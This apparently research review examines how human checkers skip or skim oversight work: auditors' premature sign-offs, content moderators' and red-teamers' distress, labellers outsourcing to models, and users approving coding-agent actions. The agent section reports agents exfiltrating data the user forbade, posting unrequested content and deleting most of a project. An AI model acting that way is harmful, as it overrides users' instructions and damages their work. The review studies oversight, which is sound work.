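A technique called randomised response gives people more protection. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer the sensitive question, and those who get tails say whether their phone number ends in 0 or 1, as about a fifth of numbers do. Nobody can tell which question a "yes" answers, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who would say yes to the sensitive one. If 49 percent of the whole group answer yes, the phone numbers account for about 10 points. The other 39 points come from the half who answered the sensitive question, so about 78 percent of that half said yes.

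*A Comparative-Examination of Auditor Premature Sign-Offs* (Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, 1997) used a version of this technique with American auditors. Over 78 percent admitted at least one premature sign-off in a year, and the average was almost ten. Auditors asked directly reported significantly fewer. In another American survey, which Pierce and Sweeney cite, only 25 percent admitted ever signing off prematurely when asked directly.

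Differences between countries probably reflect how willing auditors are to admit to shortcuts as well as how often they take them. Pierce and Sweeney cite a French survey in which 92 percent of auditors said they had never signed off a step prematurely, compared with 28 percent in Ireland. Yet the French auditors admitted to four milder shortcuts, such as superficial reviews, slightly more often than the Irish auditors did. French auditors may really avoid signing off steps prematurely, or they may just be less willing to admit it.

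An older American survey shows a similar pattern. In *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002) compare the answers of 150 junior auditors with the penalties their firms imposed for each practice. Seventy-nine percent admitted moving hours between tasks on their time sheets, which carried no penalty, and 60 percent admitted accepting weak explanations, which could lead to a reprimand. Only 21 percent admitted premature sign-off, for which they could lose their jobs. Arnold and colleagues conclude that fewer auditors resort to more serious practices. That is plausible, but people also have more reason to lie about an offence that could get them dismissed.

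Even the highest of these figures doesn't mean that auditors skip most steps. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed 409 staff of large American firms, and 85 percent said they signed off on unfinished steps rarely, very rarely or never. Ten times a year is less than once a month, which some people would call rare. A few auditors who do it constantly may also raise the average.

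### The reasons auditors give

Willett and Page (1996), in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, surveyed people who had recently passed the final exams of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. According to Arnold and colleagues, 60.5 percent gave budget pressure as a reason for considering irregular methods, 41.1 percent gave unimportant work and 30.3 percent gave boring work. The figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some people gave more than one reason.

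The sample size behind these percentages is uncertain. Arnold and colleagues list it as 112, but 60.5 percent of 112 isn't a whole number. All three percentages would fit a group of 185, of which 112 people would be 60.5 percent. The 112 may therefore be the number who blamed the budget, though this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

The 30.3 percent figure is unusually direct evidence for overseer aversion, since it comes from trained checkers who said they had considered cutting work short partly because it was dull. The evidence is limited, though, because people who consider a shortcut don't always take it. Also, an auditor who called a step both boring and unimportant might have done an equally boring step that seemed to matter.

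Boredom may rank third partly because it is the least flattering answer. Blaming the budget puts the fault on the firm, and calling a step unimportant makes skipping it sound like professional judgement, but admitting to boredom offers no such excuse. Boredom can also lead an auditor to put off a dull test until too little time remains, and the auditor may then honestly remember being short of time. People don't always know their own reasons. In Kool and colleagues' card experiment, twelve participants favoured the easier deck without noticing that the decks differed.

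Raghunathan's respondents most often said they skipped a step because it wasn't essential or they lacked time. Senior staff were the most likely to sign off prematurely, and the reason they gave most often was low risk. They may often have been right about the risk. Auditors who choose to spend limited hours on riskier accounts are setting priorities rather than avoiding work they dislike.

But auditors can set priorities without signing for work they haven't done. An auditor who thinks a step is pointless can ask the manager to remove it, and 20 percent of Pierce and Sweeney's respondents at least sometimes asked for and obtained a smaller programme when the budget was tight. The others may have expected a refusal or wanted to avoid the conversation, much as Bennett and Hatfield's junior auditors avoided questioning an older manager. None of these surveys included a question about why people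 signed for a skipped step instead of noting that they had skipped it.

Auditors may skip steps partly because their firms tolerate it. Willett and Page found more irregular auditing among people who thought their firm accepted shortcuts. *The organizational response to the discovery of false sign-off* (2011) cites experiments and interviews suggesting that false sign-off may persist because supervisors don't discourage it enough when they find it. A rule threatening dismissal has little force if a supervisor who discovers a missing test just asks the trainee to go back and do it.

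### Tight budgets and dull steps

In *Auditor time budget pressure*, Otley and Pierce (1996) surveyed audit seniors in Ireland, who run the work on site, and found that shortcuts were much more frequent when the seniors saw their time budgets as unattainable. The seniors described both the budgets and their own conduct, so some of the link could be self-justification. Someone who has cut corners has a reason to remember the budget as impossible.

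Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004) avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they set the time pressure themselves. Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022) summarise the results in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*. Time pressure made auditors more willing to accept doubtful evidence. It also led them to cut samples short, but mainly where the risk of an error in the accounts was low, so their choices were fairly sensible. The experiment varied time pressure and risk but not how tedious the work was, so it can't show whether auditors would also skip the dullest checks first.

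Nehme and colleagues describe a study from a developing country in which premature sign-off rose as budgets tightened, then fell when they became extremely tight. Perhaps auditors see no point in falsifying steps if they would still miss the budget.

Many auditors respond to a tight budget by giving up their own time. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, 93 percent at least sometimes worked harder and recorded all their hours, and 37 percent did some work in their own time without recording it. Only 19 percent said they reduced the quality of the work to meet the budget, down from 36 percent in Otley and Pierce's earlier survey.

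Shortcuts hardly changed, though they should have become rarer too if tight budgets were their main cause. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (nearly always), the average for premature sign-off fell from 2.06 to 2.02, while the combined score for four other shortcuts rose from 8.5 to 8.7. Pierce and Sweeney infer that something besides tight budgets was causing them. Possible causes include boredom and changes in audit methods, which by then left more to the judgement of junior staff. The later survey also included more junior auditors than the earlier one, and it measured how people said they responded to budgets, which may differ from what they did.

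Pierce and Sweeney also asked in which parts of an audit premature sign-off happens. Sixty-three percent of respondents said it happened at least sometimes in testing a client's internal controls (its safeguards against error and fraud), and 58 percent said the same of vouching expenses (checking recorded expenses against invoices and receipts). The lowest figure was 26 percent, for cash.

Vouching may rank high because it is repetitive and auditors skip the dullest work, or because single expenses are often too small to affect the accounts and auditors skip the least important work. The survey did not include ratings of how boring or how important respondents found each area. With both ratings, researchers could test whether auditors skip duller areas more often than other areas they consider equally important.

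More documentation didn't reliably prevent premature sign-off. Internal controls had both the most documentation and the most premature sign-off of any area. But in that area and in stock counts, auditors who typically saw less documentation reported slightly more premature sign-off. These correlations were weak, at about −0.2, and causation could run in either direction, since people who skip a test have less to write down.

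Nehme and colleagues' own survey covered 145 auditors at the four largest firms in the UK. Respondents gave their opinions about auditors in general, rather than admissions about their own work, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). They agreed that auditors with tight budgets do unrecorded work in their personal time (average 2.01). The average was 3.17 for premature sign-off and 3.89 for falsely claiming in the working papers to have performed a control.

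These averages can't be converted into rates, because a score of 3 meant "no opinion" and a sharply divided group could average the same as an indifferent one. Nehme and colleagues conclude at one point that auditors under pressure are unwilling to accept weak explanations from clients, but the average for that statement was 3.01, which indicates neither agreement nor disagreement.

Trainees disagreed more strongly than experienced auditors with the statement that controls are falsely recorded, with averages of 4.19 and 3.72. Experienced auditors review trainees' work and may have caught some of them recording controls falsely. Trainees also write most of the working papers, so agreeing with the statement would mean accusing their own group.

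The survey had no statement about boredom, but an experienced manager commented that the "massive documentation" the firm's methods require may push some juniors to sign off steps prematurely to meet deadlines. Tedium and time pressure are hard to separate in that account, because the paperwork uses up the time. Respondents as a group were evenly balanced on whether documentation has this effect.

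### What regulators find

Regulators inspect a selection of finished audits, so their results don't depend on auditors admitting that they skipped steps. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does these inspections. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm issued its opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence to support it. In its inspection report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of 64 audits. It cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the audited company's accounts were materially wrong.

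Deloitte's result was typical of the four largest firms in 2025. Flook (2026) reports in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that their deficiency rate fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The next two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had rates of 33 and 34 percent in 2025.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the regulator may have changed rather than the auditors. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the regulator's board, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, but it published none for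 this one.

The high rates at Grant Thornton and BDO show that inspectors were still finding faults. The largest firms may really have improved, or the regulator may have gone easier on the most influential ones, as the article suggests. The evidence for leniency is only circumstantial because the process is confidential. As with the food inspectors, a fall in recorded faults could mean better work by the people inspected or weaker checking by the inspectors.

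The rates also vary widely with the kind of audit. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39 percent across all the firms it inspected in 2024. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of audits of brokerage firms in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspected 116 audits in its latest cycle and judged that 79 percent needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). About 24 audits had more serious problems. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that, at the largest firms, inspectors still find problems in work that requires auditors to use judgement and challenge the client, such as valuing assets or deciding when to count revenue.

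Auditors most often report false signatures in other areas. This is partly because the FRC deliberately focuses its inspections on the greatest risks, which rarely include checking expenses against invoices. Inspectors can also detect poor judgement more easily than missing work. When an auditor accepts a client's optimistic valuation too readily, the file contains the reasoning, which an inspector can criticise. But if an auditor signs for 25 invoices after looking at only ten, the file may contain the same invoices and signature as it would if the auditor had looked at them all.

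## Surveys and interviews with moderators, data labellers and red-teamers

Researchers have asked content moderators a lot about how the work feels but little about skipped steps, the reverse of what they have asked auditors. In recent surveys, roughly a quarter to a half of moderators reported serious psychological distress, but none of the surveys measured whether those moderators made worse decisions. There is less evidence about red-teamers and data labellers.

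### How much distress moderators report

Research on these workers is new. In *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (2021), Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues found no scientific study of how common post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was among moderators, a workforce they put at about 100,000 people. Two of the authors worked for TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators.

Ruth Spence's group at Middlesex University in London then ran two surveys using the CORE-10, which has ten questions about anxiety, low mood, trauma and everyday functioning over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40. A score of 10 or less counts as non-clinical, and 25 or more as severe.

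*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) surveyed moderators recruited through professional networks and social media. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed moderators at a single company that moderates for the entertainment industry, and 160 of about 200 replied. This high response rate reduces the risk of over-representing people harmed by their job, who may be keener than others to answer an open survey about it.

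Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, gave the CORE-10 to 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. They recruited through online groups of moderators. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave separate questionnaires for PTSD and depression to 166 moderators, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and to another 19 in the Seattle area.

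| Survey | Respondents | Share with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues, 2024 | 188, mostly in Europe | 34.6% moderate-to-severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 at one company, mostly in Asia | 24.4% moderate-to-severe distress |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 in Africa, 83 of them former moderators | 55% moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 | 25.9% probable PTSD, 48.5% probable depression |
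| Gauthier and colleagues, United States | 19 | 26.3% probable PTSD, 42.1% probable depression |

The gap between the African moderators and the others is wider than these percentages suggest. Spence and DeMarco sorted everyone into healthy, low-to-mild and moderate-to-severe, so their top band includes people with moderate distress. Abdelkadir and colleagues put moderate distress in a separate band and left it out of the 55 percent. Average scores, which don't depend on these bands, were 21.9 for the African moderators and 10.7 for the company's moderators.

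Whether 10.7 is high depends on the comparison. It is more than double the general-population average of 4.7 that Spence and DeMarco cite, but only slightly above the 9.9 that Abdelkadir and colleagues cite. Spence and DeMarco also mention a study in which 17.2 percent of students had moderate-to-severe distress, which isn't very far below the 24.4 percent among their moderators.

Some of the higher figures in circulation are wrong. Pendse and colleagues cite the 2024 survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1 percent of moderators, but that figure covers everyone except the 6.9 percent who scored as healthy, including people with low or mild distress. Gauthier and colleagues write at one point that about half their international sample probably had PTSD. That figure, 47.8 percent, covers only the 90 people who reported a trauma serious enough to qualify for the diagnosis. In the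 full sample of 166, 43 people (about 26 percent) scored above the cutoff.

Questionnaires can also indicate more illness than clinical interviews do. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. They diagnosed a current mood disorder in three of the 19, and in none of a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Gauthier and colleagues describe the moderators as eight times as likely to have such a disorder, but three cases against none are too few to support such a precise figure. On the depression questionnaire, 42 percent of the moderators and 31 percent of the comparison group scored above the cutoff, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been unwell.

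Secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering, is harder to put a rate on. Spence's group measured it with a 17-question scale that covers things like intrusive thoughts and distrust of other people. Scores can range from 17 to 85, and Spence and DeMarco's moderators averaged 44, but the researchers didn't convert these scores into a share of people with a disorder. Gauthier and colleagues counted how often moderators had unwanted memories of work material. Their international moderators averaged 13 in two weeks, though the number varied greatly from person to person.

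### The content or the job

If disturbing material causes the distress, moderators who see more of it should be worse off. Spence's group reported this dose-response pattern in both of its surveys, but in the later one most of the increase seems to come with daily exposure. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, Spence and DeMarco estimated average distress at 16.9 for moderators who saw distressing content daily, 12.7 for those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 12.3 for those who saw it less often. Daily exposure may leave people no time to recover, or the moderators who see distressing content every day may also see worse content.

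The 2024 survey is the main source of the dispute. Moderators who saw distressing material daily were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. Spence and colleagues then added three factors to their statistical model: whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, whether anyone told them how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. With these factors included, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that good colleagues and feedback reduce the effect of the content.

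That may be right, but there are other possible explanations for the result. Teams that handle the worst material may also have the worst managers. Distress may make people withdraw from colleagues or feel guilty about breaks, in which case the added factors would be partly symptoms of distress. The researchers raise this possibility for breaks. A more direct test would be to compare how much daily exposure harms moderators with and without good support, but their analysis didn't include this comparison.

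Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators' daily hours spent on distressing content didn't clearly predict PTSD or depression scores. Most of the moderators spent only a few hours a day on it, perhaps because employers had set limits, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of longer exposure. A poor workplace culture was associated with more depression, but not with more PTSD.

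Pay doesn't obviously explain the results either. Most of the American moderators earned at least $90,000 a year and most of the international ones earned $30,000 or less, yet similar shares of both groups scored above the cutoffs. But the Americans spent longer on distressing material, averaging 4.7 hours a day compared with 3.0, and 19 people are too few for a firm comparison.

Trust in the employer seems to matter. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who worried that its counselling wasn't confidential scored about five points higher for distress than those who didn't. That gap is slightly larger than the one between daily and less frequent exposure. But distress may partly cause the worry, since distressed people have more to keep private. Working conditions seem to matter too. Of 89 moderators who had moved to the company from customer support, half said their wellbeing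 had improved. Moderation was presumably the nastier job, but the company had designed a wellbeing service specifically for it.

The African moderators had several reasons for distress besides the content. They told Abdelkadir and colleagues about job adverts that mentioned customer service or translation, work permits that had expired and left them afraid of the police, and at most two therapists for more than 200 people on a shift. About two-thirds of the moderators also saw distressing material several times a day.

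More frequent exposure to distressing content might explain only roughly three of the African moderators' 11 extra points of distress. At Spence and DeMarco's company, 29 percent of moderators saw such content daily, and daily exposure added about 4.5 points. The estimate assumes that every African moderator saw it daily and that the effect was the same size. The rest of the gap could come from working conditions, but it could also come from more violent material or from recruiting through groups that include union members. Among the African moderators, more frequent exposure was also associated with more distress, by 0.9 points for each step up a seven-level frequency scale, or 5.4 points from bottom to top.

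Leaving the job didn't end the distress. Among TikTok moderators, 16 of 34 former workers had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, compared with 14 of 44 current ones, and 38 of 49 former Meta moderators had distress at that level. The most distressed moderators may have left first, or symptoms may have emerged after people left. Former moderators with another job scored about four points lower on distress than those without one. Losing an income is itself distressing, but severe distress also makes it harder to find work.

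Both the content and the working conditions probably cause harm, and what an employer should change depends on which matters more. If the content causes most of the harm, the employer should reduce how much of it people see, through shorter spells on the worst queues, automatic removal or blurring. If working conditions cause most of it, better pay, secure contracts, proper breaks and confidential counselling would help more. Showing moderators less of the material may also weaken oversight by reducing how much they check, whereas giving them secure contracts or valid work permits would not make them miss violations.

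### Playing the attacker

Red-teamers prompt models to produce the material that upsets them. Pendse and colleagues describe testers who adopt the views and coded language of white supremacists to find out whether a model will write racist content. The researchers call this "interactional labor" because the tester and the model produce the harmful text together. The tester then has to document the output, judge how harmful it is, and start again.

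Red-teaming could cause a kind of distress that moderators are less likely to feel, because red-teamers ask for the harmful material themselves. A moderator can blame whoever posted a video of a beating, but a red-teamer may have persuaded a model to describe one. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that good testers need an "antagonistic imagination", and that using it can cause moral injury, the distress of violating one's own moral code by acting or failing to act.

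Pendse and colleagues use evidence from other kinds of work to support the idea that taking part in harm is worse for people than watching it. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety, which some researchers tie to their part in the killing. These comparisons make the idea plausible, but red-teamers, unlike the soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, know that they have no real victims.

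Pendse and colleagues cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and constant watchfulness among red-teamers. They quote two testers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". Much of the other direct testimony comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which is based on a survey of 67 people and interviews with 22 in the summer of 2023. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming. Six of those seven interviewees also moderated or labelled content, so it is hard to know which work caused which symptom.

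Not all red-teamers find the work distressing. Pendse and colleagues report that testers who answered questions about their wellbeing in an Anthropic study felt positive about the task. This needn't contradict the other accounts, because someone can enjoy outwitting a model and still have a nightmare about what it wrote. Some topics, such as bad financial advice, are also unlikely to cause nightmares. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a typical red-teamer is traumatised, and the published evidence can't be used to estimate how many are.

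If red-teamers do avoid the worst material, their employers will have trouble noticing. Unreviewed items stay in a moderator's queue, but a red-teamer chooses which attacks to try, and nothing records the ones nobody tried. A red-teamer who can't face writing as a child abuser might submit 50 inventive attacks on other subjects, and the report would look thorough.

### What distress does to the checking

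The most detailed accounts of how moderators handle disturbing items come from 11 interviews with people whose work included reviewing child sexual abuse material. *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) describes how the work affected them, and *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (Spence, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) describes how they coped.

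Many of these moderators learned to shut down emotionally, usually over their first few months. One tried to analyse the material as if it were a television series. Another said that colleagues seemed to "transform into robots". The African moderators described something similar, and one said that when a person crashed on the road in a video, "it's just funny, it's not real."

Numbness could make moderators more accurate or less. A moderator who feels less may be able to look at an image for as long as the decision requires, but one who has come to see violence as normal may miss milder violence or judge it acceptable. The interviews establish that people go numb, but measuring the effect on accuracy would require comparing their decisions before and after that happens.

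Distress made at least one moderator look at the material for longer. This person felt responsible for making sure that a child in it wasn't, in some sense, alone. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues observe that moderators who couldn't keep an emotional distance from victims sometimes saw more of the content than their job required. This is the opposite of overseer aversion, although it may be worse for the moderator.

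Others avoided particular items openly. In one team, people could ask, "Can somebody please take it over", when an image was too much for them. Someone still checked the image. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite reports that African moderators can't skip an item however graphic it is, whereas moderators in the United States can. A ban on skipping leaves a moderator who can't bear to watch with only hidden ways to avoid the item, such as looking away and guessing.

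People in related jobs limit what they see. Spence, Harrison and colleagues cite research in which police officers who investigate child abuse online controlled when, where and for how long they viewed the material. In another study they cite, journalists lied to avoid taking on traumatic stories. The police officers may have been pacing themselves sensibly, since they could return to the evidence later. Moderators can't return to an item later if they have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, which Spence and DeMarco give as typical.

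Drug and alcohol use is a more worrying sign. In the African survey, 37 of 134 people said they were still using drugs or medication to cope with their mental health, and some interviewees described colleagues using drugs to get through the work. The survey counted drugs and medication together, although prescribed medication might well help someone concentrate, while intoxication at work would probably make their decisions worse.

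Some moderators leave the job, and one of the 11 said that turnover was higher among people working on the most traumatic content than among those handling bullying or election misinformation. Staff also often left when they had children or planned to. Others took time off, including one who was away for two or three days after seeing something especially disturbing. Frequent departures probably weaken checking of the most traumatic content, because new staff have to learn complicated rules while they adjust to the material.

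Departures also make surveys of current staff harder to interpret. The 2024 survey found no link between time in the job and distress, which could mean that people get used to the work or that those who couldn't stand it had left. In *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, 2022), over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts. Those who had moderated for longer had a worse time doing it, so experience doesn't reliably protect even the people who stay.

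A TikTok moderator described finishing all the available videos in an hour, then refreshing an empty queue because managers sent warning letters to people whose recorded activity fell too low. This is the clearest example in these interviews of work done only to look busy, and it did not involve disturbing content. No video went unchecked, but the activity record measured clicking, so a moderator who wanted to skim could presumably satisfy it just as easily.

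Employers commonly audit a sample of decisions and expect moderators to get more than 95 percent right. This gives moderators a reason to look properly, and one of the African moderators complained that a tool that greys out parts of images lowers accuracy by making people miss violations. But an accuracy score, like an approval rate, is not very informative when violations are rare. If 4 percent of items break the rules, a moderator who approved everything without looking would score 96 percent.

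The same audits could show whether, as a moderator's distress rises, the gap widens between their misses on disturbing items and on mild ones. Gauthier and colleagues suggest treating slower reactions as a possible sign of stress, but a moderator who dislikes the work might speed up. Measuring distress by questionnaire depends on honest answers. Several of the moderators in Africa believed that company counsellors' conversations with them had reached their managers, so an outside researcher would probably get more honest answers.

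### Labellers who hand the work to a model

Data labellers can avoid a tedious task by asking a language model to do it. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and software that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. Models have since become far better and more widely used, so this estimate is a poor guide to current behaviour. It also may not apply to labellers who only click on the better of two answers, because the workers in the study were writing, which a model can do from start to finish.

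*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers who pay online workers for data. It asks what made them suspect that workers had used a model, how reliable their detection tools were, and whether the problem had changed how they run studies. It ends by asking whether they used generative AI to fill in the survey itself. The detailed questions go only to researchers who collected written answers, which is reasonable because written answers can contain clues to their origin. A click on "answer A is better" contains none, so it is harder to tell whether a worker used a model to make the choice.

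Workers may hand tasks to a model for reasons other than aversion. Those paid by the task earn more per hour if a model does it, whether or not they find it dull. Some may believe the model's answer will be better than theirs. If workers handed over dull tasks more often than interesting ones of equal pay and length, that would be evidence of aversion.

The effect on oversight is the same whatever the labeller's motive for using a model. A developer who pays for human judgements of one model may instead receive another model's judgements, including any mistakes the two models share. Planted test items may not reveal this, because a labeller who has read nothing will still pass every test and earn the bonus if the second model spots the planted faults. The labels may be more accurate than the labeller's own would have been, but the developer no longer has an independent human check.

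## How people approve the actions and code of AI agents

Users of coding agents approve nearly every action the agents ask to take, and in one large experiment most people approved a plainly dangerous command. Studies of these approvals are the most direct evidence on AI oversight because their participants are actually overseeing AI. They suggest that people often approve requests without reading much. Habit, haste and uninformative requests seem to explain more of this than dislike of reviewing does, although no study set out to measure dislike.

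### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on people using Claude Code, its coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

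Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic also tested auto mode, a feature in which a language model decides whether each action may go ahead, on the same commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

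Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, but it doesn't easily explain why about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early in a session. Some may not have understood it. Others may already have had the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Dangerous commands were also rare, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The fall also comes from comparing different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late groups should have been similar if the software chose at random when to show the command, but otherwise the late group may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start and so got through more prompts.

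Growing trust would also produce a fall. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how often requests are dangerous and sees n safe ones in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from few observations, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next request is dangerous. That is one in seven after five safe requests and one in 52 after fifty. A tester who read less closely as this estimate fell would be learning sensibly, although a one-in-52 chance of danger still justifies reading a line of text. The experiment can't distinguish this kind of learning from habituation or tiredness, and it doesn't show whether testers found the prompts tedious.

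The testers had no stake in the code, and people may read more closely when a command could delete their own work. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment isn't obviously careless. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in finding a wide gap. A gap of 75 percentage points probably wouldn't disappear in a more realistic test, but 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own projects.

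Adding human review to auto mode's check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers blocked just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. If they were tired of all supervision, or trusted the agent completely, they would presumably approve nearly all plans too.

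The form of the request may explain the difference. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt interrupts the work, often with a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things users approve, and raw commands as the least informative. A plan is probably also less tedious to read, so the difference could reflect dislike of reviewing as well as a lack of information.

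But plans may also need changing more often than commands. A user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a command usually carries out something they have already asked for. If 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands needed changing, fully attentive users would produce the same figures. The approval rate for commands has also risen, from 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier engineering article. Users may be approving more commands out of habit, or better models may be proposing fewer bad ones.

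An experiment on the design of approval requests avoids this problem because everyone judged the same kinds of action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

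Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
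| The same facts, with relevant steps linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with fuller displays approved nearly as many harmless requests as people with the short description, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. They took about twice as long and rated the work as much more demanding, but they made better decisions. So at least some approvals of unsafe requests come from missing information, and those don't count as overseer aversion. The difference between the last two displays is less certain, because with 20 people in each group it could be due to chance.

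These volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and half of the requests deserved rejection. Someone facing hundreds of mostly harmless requests might not keep spending half a minute on each. The experiment shows that people will do more demanding checking for a short time, but it provides little evidence about whether they would still do it at the end of a working day.

People also distinguished between requests in Yan's experiment, where they reviewed a short queue of actions described in plain language. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action allowed the unrequested call to the airport, but only seven allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling. People approving by reflex would have allowed both at similar rates. Yan's participants blocked a much larger share of the unrequested actions than Anthropic's testers blocked of the dangerous commands.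 The plain wording may have helped, but people also had more reason to expect a problem because unrequested actions were common in Yan's queue.

### Switching the prompts off

Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, according to Anthropic, and 62 percent of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, so in practice it can do almost anything.

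When a user switches off a prompt, a company can see from the settings that nobody reviewed the actions it covered, whereas an unread approval leaves no such trace. The 97 percent approval rate covers only the requests that users still receive, because they have switched off many prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't tell them enough to make an informed decision. Some reports involved both. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

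The researchers collected most of the reports from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and the rest mainly from forums, social media and blogs. They labelled 100 reports themselves, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. The reports show how damage happens but not how often, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Users had let the agent act freely in 80 of the reports, or 28 percent, and a similar share of Claude Code sessions, a quarter, start without approval prompts. These figures cover different products and periods, but they illustrate why the 80 reports alone don't show that turning off prompts makes damage more likely.

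Other parts of the system failed more often than users did. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around it contributed to 218. Some careful users would therefore have had little chance of preventing the damage.

The researchers attribute turning off prompts to fatigue, since users would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session. Tedium could be part of this, but each prompt also stops the agent until the user responds, so someone who turns prompts off may dislike reading them, waiting, or both. The user's later behavior would help distinguish these motives. Someone who minds only the waiting could let the agent finish and then review the result carefully, as 52 percent of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they do.

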